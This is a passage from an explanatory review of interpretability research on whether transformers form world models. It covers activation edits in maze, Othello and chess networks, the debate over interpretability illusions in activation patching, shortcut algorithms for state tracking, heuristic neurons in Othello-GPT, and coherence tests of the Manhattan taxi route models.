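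Fitting an autoencoder requires no labels, so researchers don't have to choose between labels such as "black" and "mine" in advance, but they still have to find out what each feature represents. Spies and colleagues trained decision trees to predict from the features whether the maze contained a particular connection. In Terry, one feature was usually enough. In Stan, the prediction required two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. They suspect that earlier edits with linear probes failed on networks like Stan because pushing along the probe's direction also disturbed the shared feature.

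The features also depend on the heads' output. Replacing a head's output with its average from mazes without a given connection weakened the feature for that connection. In Stan, the affected features were those for the squares the head attends to.

To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature at every semicolon in the list to the highest value they had seen for it. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then wrote the path that the altered maze required. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for a passage between (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry's path went through it, although the input didn't list it. They tested each connection on 200 mazes that the network had solved correctly before the edit.

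Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the difference in Terry is more informative because Stan's removals aren't a fair test. Testing a removal required starting with a maze that had one more connection than usual, and Stan couldn't handle such long inputs even without an edit.

Spies and colleagues suggest that Terry relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible explanation is that the edits are unequal. Adding a connection writes it at up to 35 semicolons at full strength, while removing one erases it at the single semicolon where it normally appears. Removal may also fail because the two squares' tokens are still in the input, so later layers can attend to them directly and recover the connection, much as later layers in Othello-GPT partly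 undo an edit. Separating these explanations would require editing intermediate features and tokens together.

Adding connections to Stan's input made it fail, but adding them to its activations sometimes led it to the right path. So its route-finding could handle mazes larger than its input format allowed, and its failure on longer lists of connections came at least partly from its position vectors.

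These edits are good evidence that both networks use the connections they represent, but weaker evidence that the networks had to work out much about the maze. A simple probe could find any connection in the raw input by checking the two squares before each semicolon. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, the connections would be causal but not learned, whereas Othello-GPT's board representation meets both criteria.

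### When the edit creates the effect

An edit can change the output as predicted even if the network never normally uses the edited direction. Makelov and colleagues show how with the same three-value network. They use activation patching along a single direction v, which copies only the component along v from run A into run B:

x_patched = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

Suppose run A has the input 5 and hidden values (5, 0, 5), while run B has the input 1 and hidden values (1, 0, 1). The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines h₁ and h₂. Replacing run B's component along v with run A's changes run B's hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then (2 × 2) + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

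But the patch didn't change h₃, which carries the signal in every normal run. It acted along a direction that combines h₁, which differs between the runs but can't affect the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but is zero in every normal run. Because h₁ differs, the patch makes h₂ nonzero, and this changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ a *dormant* pathway and the misleading result an interpretability illusion.

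Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and GPT-2 has to supply that person's name. It gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". Earlier work had traced this to attention heads that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov's team used an optimisation method to search for a direction that would make "John" more likely than "Mary" when they patched it from a sentence with the names swapped. They searched both the residual stream and a feed-forward layer that the earlier work had found unimportant for this task.

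| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The numbers are the average fall in the log-odds for the right name, so above 100% GPT-2 came to prefer the wrong one. The "disconnected part" is the part that later computations can't read or, in the residual stream, that the three most relevant heads can't read. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on this part and vanished when the whole layer was patched. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on it.

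In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test can also reject a genuine direction. In the small network, h₃ alone is the direction (0, 0, 1). Its component along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that component changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5. By this test, the direction that carries the signal would look like an illusion. They also point out that the patches to the feed-forward layer reversed at most 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

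Makelov and colleagues argued that a partial effect still matters, because three such layers together could reverse the answer. They also accept that a layer could in principle contain two real signals that cancel out, which patching the whole layer would miss. In their most convincing control, they gave the feed-forward layer random weights, so it had learned nothing about names, and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part isn't a sufficient test by itself, but the random-weight result shows that a successful patch isn't sufficient either.

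The Othello, chess and maze edits are less exposed to this problem for two reasons. First, they all act on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because everything the network has computed at a token passes through it. Second, their directions come from probes fitted to the board or autoencoders fitted to the activations, not from a search for directions that change the output. Training a probe does not reward putting weight on a direction that never varies in normal runs.

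### Activations that no input would produce

Another difficulty is that no input to the small network produces the patched values (3, 2, 1), because its normal hidden values all have the form (x, 0, x). Adding a direction to the residual stream can also produce vectors that a network would never compute by itself, and its behaviour on those vectors may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Karvonen found that increasing skill too much made the chess network output illegal moves and random characters.

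Copying all the activations from a real run reduces this risk, but it changes everything that differs between the two games, not just one disc. It is also impossible for a board that no game can reach, because there is no real run to copy. These unreachable Othello boards are the best test of whether the network has stored whole positions, but testing them requires activations outside the normal range. The edits probably did not simply disrupt the network, because a disrupted network would be unlikely to predict the legal moves for these boards with so few errors.

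A common control is to push the activations equally far in a random direction. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any chosen one by about 1/√512, or 0.04, so the random push changes the represented disc about 4% as much as the real edit does. If it changed the predictions just as well, the real edit's effect would not be evidence that the model uses the represented disc. But most edits should pass this control easily, because most directions barely affect the output. A harder test is to push equally far in the direction for another square, which should change the legal moves around that square and no others.

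The Othello and chess papers compare their main edits with no edit, rather than with edits in a random direction. This matters little for Othello, because a random edit would be very unlikely to produce the exact legal moves for a chosen board. A random-direction control would be more useful in chess, where any edit that made the network choose a different piece would usually give a legal move on the edited board. A random edit might therefore account for some of the rise in legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%.

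### Measuring side effects

Even an edit in the right direction may change more than its target. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a more powerful edit may replace the old state more thoroughly, but it may also do more "collateral damage", making it hard to tell which change affected the output.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scores for both sides of this trade-off. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changes the property it is meant to change. *Selectivity* measures how far it leaves other properties alone. *Reliability* combines them in a harmonic mean:

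reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is zero. An ordinary average would give it half marks.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes selectivity by using a separate probe to read another property before and after the edit. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in that reading to the largest change possible. Suppose we edit C4 and the probe for D4 goes from 90% mine, 5% yours and 5% empty to 60%, 30% and 10%. Thirty percentage points have moved, out of a possible 95, so selectivity is 1 − 0.30/0.95 = 0.68. If completeness is 0.95, reliability is about 0.8.

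The 2026 paper compares four editing methods on language tasks, using Llama 3 and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its own method, HDMI, changed the target property completely and generally had the highest reliability, although an older gradient method was more selective on one set of tasks. So the choice of method affects the result, and an edit may fail even if the network uses the property.

In board games, counting errors in legal moves partly checks whether an edit was selective. The Othello score covers every legal move, so an edit to C4 that also damaged D4 would usually add or remove a legal move and raise the error count. The average of 0.1 errors suggests there was little such damage, at least to squares that matter for the next move. The check is weaker in chess because Karvonen sampled only five moves from each position. His heat map with the blurred pawns shows that a network can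 make legal moves from a partly damaged board.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The remaining objection concerns how researchers connect activations with states. Under *causal abstraction*, an influential approach, a network implements an algorithm if we can map its activations to the algorithm's variables so that editing the activations and editing the corresponding variables have matching effects. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the maps are unrestricted, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

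Suppose an Othello network predicts legal moves correctly by some unknown method. For each board, a researcher could choose an activation vector that leads to the right moves and have the map from activations to boards label that vector with the board. "Setting the board" would then mean inserting the chosen vector, and the predictions would always change as they should. But the edit's success wouldn't show how the network works, because the map already specifies which vector goes with which board.

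Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the restriction assumes the network encodes information linearly. Without that assumption, they see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its fit. They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

The theorem is a bigger problem for the original Othello edits than for the later ones. Li and colleagues used a non-linear probe, though a small one, and tested the edits on boards that were not in the network's training data. Nanda and colleagues used only three directions per square at each layer. These 192 directions have to work for every position, so they can't store a separate answer for each board. Adding one of them changed the network's moves to match the edited board almost every time.

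## How the state is computed: update rules, shortcuts and heuristics

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves, so the network uses that representation. But the edits don't show how the network computes the board. An ordinary Othello program replays the game, flipping discs after each move and starting the next move from the result. A network might instead infer the board from many local cues that usually agree with the rules, or compute it by an exact method that skips the intermediate boards. The fourth premise, that the network updates the state by a general rule, would clearly be true if the network worked like the program. It would be doubtful if the network relied on local cues, and hard to apply if the network used a method that never updates a state.

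### Skipping to the final state

Suppose a lamp starts off, and each token either presses its switch (1) or does nothing (0). For the tokens 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, we could follow the lamp step by step: on, on, off, on, on, off, off. Counting the presses is quicker. There are four, an even number, so the lamp ends up off. A single transformer layer can do this, because attention can add up all the earlier tokens at once and the feed-forward part can then check whether the sum is even.

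*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a method a *shortcut* if it computes an automaton's states exactly and the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

Counting is not enough if the world has walls. Suppose an agent starts on square 2 of a corridor with four squares and stays where it is whenever it walks into a wall:

| Move | start | right | right | right | left | right | right | left | left |
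|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights minus lefts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Actual square | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The agent ends on square 2, but adding the final total to the starting square gives 4. A better method is to find the last time the agent was certainly at a wall. If the total has risen by three or more from some earlier point, and has not been higher since then, the agent must be at the right-hand wall, wherever it was at that earlier point. This happens after the sixth move, when the total reaches 4. The total then falls by two, which isn't enough to reach the other wall, so the agent ends on square 4 − 2 = 2.

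Liu and colleagues prove that a slightly modified two-layer transformer can find the nearest wall this way in a corridor of any length, although longer corridors and sequences need wider layers. In networks trained on the corridor, they found some attention heads that add up earlier moves with equal weight and others that attend to the agent's latest visit to one of the walls. They don't claim that the trained networks match the proof in every detail.

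Another shortcut works for every finite automaton. It treats each action as a table that gives the next square for every possible starting square, and combines the tables before looking at where the agent started:

```
right:         1→2   2→3   3→4   4→4
right, right:  1→3   2→4   3→4   4→4
```

The first layer combines neighbouring pairs of actions, the next combines pairs of pairs, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 actions, because 2⁷ is 128. Liu and colleagues prove that for a large class of automata, called *solvable*, the number of layers need not grow with the length of the sequence. Reorderings of five objects are not in this class, and tracking them takes more layers as the sequence grows, unless two classes of circuits that most researchers think are different are in fact the same.

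For most tokens, the early layers of a network that combined tables would encode the joint effect of several moves, but not the agent's square. A probe for the square would fail there even if the network's final answers were always right.

Training finds accurate solutions of some kind. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers to output the state of 19 automata after each token in random 100-token sequences. For each finite automaton, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences. Training used at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so the networks could not have memorised the answers. Training was unstable, though, and some runs got worse as they continued.

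### Where shortcuts break

A network may only partly learn a shortcut that is exact in theory. To predict the lamp, the feed-forward part has to learn which sums are even. If each training token has a 50% chance of being 1, a sequence of 100 tokens will almost always contain between 30 and 70 ones. The network will then never have had to classify the sum produced by a sequence with 90 ones, although the lamp follows the same rule there.

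Liu and colleagues found that their transformers became less accurate as the share of ones moved away from the training value, and that accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped with longer sequences but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a stored state at every token, made no errors on the same tests. A transformer that wrote out each state before computing the next and attended mainly to recent tokens also made no errors, so the weakness comes from the shortcut and not from attention itself.

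Transformers also need more information about the state during training than recurrent networks do. When Liu and colleagues hid many of the correct states for reorderings of five objects, the transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, while the LSTM still did. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar finding for code that reorders five objects and only occasionally prints the result. A recurrent network learned to track the order in all five training runs and handled longer sequences, but a transformer of the same size did not learn the task. Most recorded trajectories in this debate also lack many of the states, because a list of moves doesn't include the board positions.

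### Running out of layers

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why a transformer can't follow a long sequence by updating the state one step at a time. Information moves forward through the tokens and upward through the layers, but never back down, so a state computed from the previous one must appear at least one layer higher. An eight-layer network that followed Othello this way would run out of layers after about eight moves, and a game can have 60. Lower layers also couldn't use a state computed higher up. If the board after move 19 is ready only at layer 6, layer 3 at move 20 can't read it.

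The argument applies only to step-by-step updating. Mozer and colleagues accept that some sequences of updates can be replaced by a single simpler function, as with the lamp, and that many problems need only a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. They recommend adding recurrence, so that later tokens can use a finished state from the start.

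Recent experiments support their concern. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates to variables into four levels of difficulty: setting a value once, replacing it, adding to it, and swapping it with another variable. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, did well at those lengths on the three easier levels. One version got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, and another got worse only when they were about ten times as long. Neither version fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Recurrent networks handled the three easier levels perfectly at up to 64,000 updates.

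Liu and colleagues' transformers did much better on reorderings, probably in part because they received the correct state after every step. Large models have a similar weakness on long inputs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the two easiest levels, but fell to chance on additions and swaps at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### Two ways of tracking permutations

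Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which method trained networks actually use. They generated a million sequences, each made up of 100 *permutations* (reorderings) of three or five objects. They trained networks on most of these sequences to output the order of the objects after each permutation. Most of the networks started as Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on text.

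The networks consistently learned one of two algorithms. The *associative* algorithm combines neighbouring permutations, then pairs of pairs, like the tables for the corridor. The *parity-associative* algorithm first works out whether the final permutation is odd or even, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps to produce. This depends only on how many odd permutations the sequence contains, so the network can compute it as it would the state of the lamp. With five objects, knowing the parity eliminates 60 of the 120 possible orders. The network then combines permutations in groups to find which of the remaining orders is correct.

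To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations for the first few tokens at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. Suppose a network uses the associative algorithm on eight permutations. After two layers, token 4 holds the combined effect of permutations 1 to 4, and token 8 holds that of 5 to 8. Restoring tokens 1 to 3 at this layer isn't enough to bring back the original answer, because the changed permutation has already affected token 4, which must be restored too. The number of tokens that must be restored should therefore double with each layer, and the researchers found that it did.

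In a parity-associative network, the last token already has the parity by the middle layers. Restoring earlier tokens there can bring back everything about the original answer except its parity. Other tests distinguished the same two groups:

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Fails, or works only at the last layer | Works from fairly early layers |
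| Early attention heads | None that pick out odd permutations | Some attend to odd permutations |
| Longer sequences | Order and parity fail at the same length | Order fails before parity |
| During training | Order and parity improve together | Parity comes first |

Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They caution that a network could pass all these tests and still differ in detail from the algorithm. But the tests covered different parts of the network and gave consistent results, which makes this some of the best evidence of how a transformer computes a state.

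Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on chance, since two runs that differed only in the order of the training data sometimes produced different algorithms. Training a network on parity first led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm, which generally worked less well on longer sequences. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore both track the state well even though only one uses a heuristic.

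A network can also fail to progress beyond the heuristic. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 permutations. One task used the 12 even permutations of four objects, which fall into three classes of four. The network could track the exact permutation only briefly. From token 17 onward, it identified the right class 99.96% of the time but the right permutation only 24.98% of the time, about the same as guessing randomly among the four in that class. Shuffling the earlier tokens hardly changed its predictions, even though the exact state depends on their order.

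More training helped little, and after five million updates on all 24 permutations of four objects, a network could still track only the first nine steps exactly. Depth may partly explain why the Pythia networks did better. Four rounds of combining permutations in pairs cover only 16 permutations. Covering 100 takes seven rounds, and Pythia-160M has twelve layers.

### A bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT

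Combining tables doesn't help with Othello, because the table for a move would need an entry for every possible board. Replaying the game takes too many layers. In 2024, researchers proposed that Othello-GPT instead uses a bag of heuristics, in which each rule covers a small part of the board.

Their evidence came from individual *neurons*. In a transformer, a neuron is one unit of a feed-forward layer, which switches on for certain inputs and then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives one of their examples, neuron 421 in the network's second layer. In the terms of the "mine" and "yours" probes, its rule is:

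> If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

"Yours" here means the player who has just moved. The rule is right when the disc on A4 traps discs on B4 and C4 against that player's disc on D4. But it doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, or on whether D4 has a disc. If D4 is empty and A4 was legal because of a diagonal, nothing in the row flips, and other neurons have to outweigh the mistake. The rule also covers only this part of this row, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere.

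In the middle and later layers, the researchers found neurons for the next stage, which is choosing a move. Each neuron switches on when certain lines of discs make a particular square legal. The probes also showed that the model's representation of a square's contents changed back and forth from layer to layer before settling, as we would expect if the model were adding up many imperfect rules. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also uses a more compact algorithm alongside these rules.

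Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT searched for such neurons systematically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active its neuron is from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The others may follow longer rules or take part in computations that involve many neurons.

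When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activity, its performance dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The replacement test is better evidence of how the network gets from board to move than of how it computes the board, because the trees received the true board as input. A tree in an early layer therefore started with the board state that the network was still computing.

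A more specific test asked whether the neurons for one pattern matter only for that pattern. For each square, the researchers chose two lines of discs that could make it legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one line, then compared positions where only that line was present with positions where only the other was. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle sixteen:

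| Effect on the legal move | Matching line | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns they seem to detect. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it. The paper cites work from 2025 that found circuits carrying changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. Those circuits don't fit the idea of a bag of local rules, and the trees can't capture them.

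### Whether local rules refute a world model

A network with so many small rules could still have a world model, because the rule for a legal move in Othello can also be written as a list of local patterns. A move is legal if, in some direction, there are one or more opposing discs followed by one of your own. Over the 60 playable squares, this gives 960 patterns. A network with one neuron per pattern would follow the rule perfectly, and a single layer of Othello-GPT has room for all 960 neurons. A conventional program also performs many small checks when it runs, even if its source code is only a few lines long.

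Whether the rules cover every case and produce one consistent state therefore matters more than how many rules there are. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires only that a simple function can read the network's representation of the board and that the representation helps determine the output, however the network computes it. Neuron 421 helps Othello-GPT compute its board representation, so the neuron's existence doesn't show that the model lacks one.

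An experiment in the 2025 paper suggests that the rules feed into a single representation. The researchers trained a linear probe to read the contents of each square, and it was 99.4% accurate. They then removed the directions the probe used from the activations and trained a new probe, which did no better than chance (33%). If different rules had produced separate copies of the board in other directions, the new probe should have detected one. The test can't exclude copies that only a non-linear probe could read.

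The heuristics weaken the case that the network learned a general rule. The single rule "flip every trapped disc" covers all the lines on the board, but a network that learns each line separately needs enough examples of each, and may have no good rule for a rare one. Its errors should therefore be concentrated in unusual positions, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

The known errors fit this prediction but don't confirm it. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This could be because late positions have longer histories, with more flips for the rules to get wrong. But the network may also rely less on the board late in the game and more on the simple cue of which squares are empty. A better test would compare common and rare lines of discs at the same point in the game.

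Othello-GPT's neurons are good evidence against a compact program that works the same way everywhere on the board, but they give little reason to think the model doesn't represent the board.

### Looking for a reusable map for each action

If a network has an update rule, we might be able to find it in the activations. Suppose a network represents the six-square world by row and column. Stepping right then always changes the activations in the same way, by adding one to the column. A researcher could learn this change from steps that start on A and D, then correctly predict the effect of a step from B.

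Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, looked for such regularities. If h is the activation vector before action a, and h′ is the vector the network actually produces after it, the candidate map is

A_a(h) = W_a h + b_a

where W_a is a grid of weights and b_a is a fixed vector. Maps of this form are called *affine*. The *one-step error* compares the predicted vector with the real one:

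error = ‖A_a(h) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖

A perfect map scores 0, and a map that changes nothing scores 1. *Composition* means applying the map for one action and then the map for another, A_b(A_a(h)), and comparing the result with the network's activations after both actions. Yang fitted the maps on some starting states or objects and tested them on others, called *held-out sources*.

This test is informative only if it can find a map when one exists. To check this, Yang built artificial activations for the 120 orders of five objects, in which each swap was an affine map. Maps fitted on 80 orders and tested on the other 40 had errors below one ten-millionth for both one and two steps. Yang then distorted the activations in two ways. Giving the held-out orders different coordinates made the errors very large, although a probe could still read every state. Placing all the orders on a gently curved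 surface barely raised the errors, so the test can detect some departures from a shared map, but not all.

Yang first applied it to Qwen3-4B, a language model that read short descriptions of containers being emptied or filled with coloured liquid:

| Layer | One-step error | Error after two actions | Did editing the state change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.54 | No detectable effect |
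| 16 | 0.35 | 0.73 | No detectable effect |
| 28 | 0.52 | 0.81 | Yes |

At layer 28, a probe could read the container's state with 83% accuracy, and edits showed that the model used this state. But the one-step maps at this layer didn't compose. Applying the two maps in turn gave almost twice the error of a single map fitted directly to both actions, which had an error of 0.44. Applying only the second map also gave a smaller error (0.69) than applying both, but Yang expected this because the second action overwrites the result of the first. In the earlier layers, the one-step maps fitted better, but edits had no effect. No layer had both a state that the model used and maps that passed the composition test.

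Qwen3-4B learned from ordinary text, so Yang also trained transformers directly on two small worlds. The first had 121 states, the points of an 11 by 11 grid whose edges wrap around. Its ten actions shifted, swapped, negated or skewed the coordinates. Each network received a starting point and up to six actions, and had to give the final point. The larger networks were over 99% accurate at these lengths but only about 7% accurate with seven to twelve actions. Yang excluded these networks from the main comparison because they had not learned the world's rules well enough for the missing maps to be informative. Even so, their activations perfectly separated pairs of actions whose order matters from pairs whose order doesn't. Sensitivity to order is therefore weak evidence of a correct update rule.

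The second world consisted of the 120 orders of five objects, with ten possible swaps. All six of the larger networks passed the accuracy tests. They also arranged the states the same way whether they had processed zero, one or two swaps. But none had affine maps that worked on held-out orders. The one-step errors, which Yang scaled differently here, averaged 1.08 and 1.00 for the two network sizes, about as bad as always predicting the average activation. In a follow-up analysis, the error was 0.26 on the orders used to fit the maps and 0.79 on the others, so the maps mostly described the examples they were fitted to.

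Evidence for a learned world model can be stronger in simpler worlds. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied small transformers trained on hidden Markov models with four states and no actions. When the tokens revealed the hidden state fairly clearly, the transition probabilities recovered from the activations were close to the true ones. As the tokens revealed less, interventions on the states had less specific effects, although every network still predicted almost as well as possible.

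Yang's result excludes only affine maps at the places tested, so the networks could still have update rules. Yang notes that an action's effect could be non-linear or depend on attention to several tokens. The test also requires a regular arrangement of states. If a network gave each of the six squares its own separate direction, a map for "right" fitted on A, D and E would contain no information about B and would fail there even if the network always handled B correctly.

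Shortcuts are another reason to expect this failure. When a transformer reads another action, it computes the vector h′ at a new token from all the earlier tokens, rather than turning h into h′. It may also combine several actions before it works out any state. An exact shortcut could therefore fail Yang's test. Beckmann and colleagues edit the taxi model's represented position before the next action, which would be a fairer test of such a network.

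## Whether the whole map is coherent: the Manhattan taxi models

A network could represent most states well and usually update them correctly, yet still lack the single consistent world that the fifth premise requires. For the Manhattan taxi models, consistency means that all the turns a model allows must fit a single street map, and that two routes to the same corner must leave the taxi with the same options. Vafa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that none of their taxi models had recovered such a map. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside one of these models and found a map that was almost entirely right. The two teams measured different things, and whether the map is coherent also depends on which routes the model learned from.

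### Why next-move accuracy misleads

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

Now take a "model" that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000. The share of states in which no column is full is

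(1000/1001)⁷ = 0.993

Every guess is legal in these states, so the model gets the next move right in over 99% of states without representing anything about the board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the automaton if it accepts exactly the legal next moves after every valid sequence. But a network that is 99% accurate may still be far from recovering it.

### Compression and distinction

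A better test comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata. It implies that in the smallest automaton for a set of rules, any two states differ in which sequences of moves they allow. The difference may appear only after several moves.

Take a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, in which walking into a wall is illegal. Squares 2 and 3 both allow a step left or right, so the next move can't distinguish them. But "left, left" is legal from square 3 and illegal from square 2. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the *interior*. The *boundary* contains the continuations that are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at the last move. Up to a length of four moves, the boundary between squares 3 and 2 is:

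- left, left
- left, right, left, left
- right, left, left, left

The interior can be very large. For one pair of boards in cumulative Connect-4, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them is four moves long, but others distinguish them only at the thirtieth move.

*Sequence compression* tests whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state, such as "right, left" and "left, right" from square 2. The pair passes only if the network accepts exactly the same continuations after both.

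*Sequence distinction* uses two histories that lead to different states. *Recall* is the share of sequences in the true boundary that the network accepts after one history and rejects after the other. If it gets two of the three sequences above right, its recall is 2/3. *Precision* is the share of sequences in the network's own boundary that are legal from one state and illegal from the other.

The uniform guesser has perfect compression because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero. A network that treated every history as a separate state could have high recall but poor compression, so neither test is enough by itself.

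Vafa and colleagues set the threshold for accepting a move at a probability of 0.01. They couldn't check every continuation, so to test compression they sampled 30 continuations after one of the two histories and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other.

### How the taxi models scored

For the shortest routes, Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides in early 2014 but computed the routes between them. For the "noisy" shortest routes, they recomputed the routes under 50 sets of random traffic delays. For the random walks, they chose a starting intersection and picked each street at random.

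All three models seemed to know the city. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. The new metrics gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
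| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but passed the compression test only half the time. The test is severe because each pair is checked on 30 continuations of 80 moves, and one rejected move among those 2,400 fails the pair. If rejections were independent, a rate of 3 in 10,000 moves would lower the score to about 0.5.

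The score also depends on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues varied it, the random-walk model's results changed like this:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold gives a perfect result, so the model has not recovered the automaton. But at a threshold of 0.0001, it comes much closer than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

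The shortest-path model was trained on efficient routes, so it may give a low probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way as well as to illegal turns. A probability threshold could then misclassify those legal turns as illegal. If this were the main reason for the model's low recall, a much lower threshold should fix it, but recall was still only 0.29 at a threshold of one in a million.

### Detours and impossible streets

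Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models could cope with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, and the model had to continue from there. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
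| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When they chose the turn the model considered least likely instead of a random one, the random-walk model's score at 75% fell to 0.51.

The experiment replaced turns and left every street open, but popular accounts describe it as closing streets. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Keyon Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Quanta Magazine also wrote of blocked streets, and took the drop as a sign that the model had a patchwork of guesses instead of a map. Accuracy fell sharply at 1% only in the models trained on shortest or noisy shortest routes.

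The best-known result is a drawing of the map implied by each model's routes. The drawing algorithm starts with the true intersections and no streets, then follows 6,400 generated routes and adds each real street they use. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a made-up street up to half a mile long, ending where the rest of the route can continue as long as possible. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that pointed east, and many streets that would have to pass over others.

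Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model with the right map could produce such a drawing by making occasional mistakes. They randomly changed some directions in correct routes, so that as many routes were invalid as in the model's output. The map drawn from these altered routes looked much more like the real one than the model's did.

This control rules out random errors in the model's turns, but not errors in tracking the taxi's position. A model could represent every street correctly but be wrong about which corner the taxi has reached. Its next several turns might all make sense from the wrong corner. To fit them, the algorithm would have to draw a long false street that isn't in the model's own map. The drawing therefore can't show whether the model has a bad map or has a good map but lost track of the taxi's position.

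### Othello and seating puzzles

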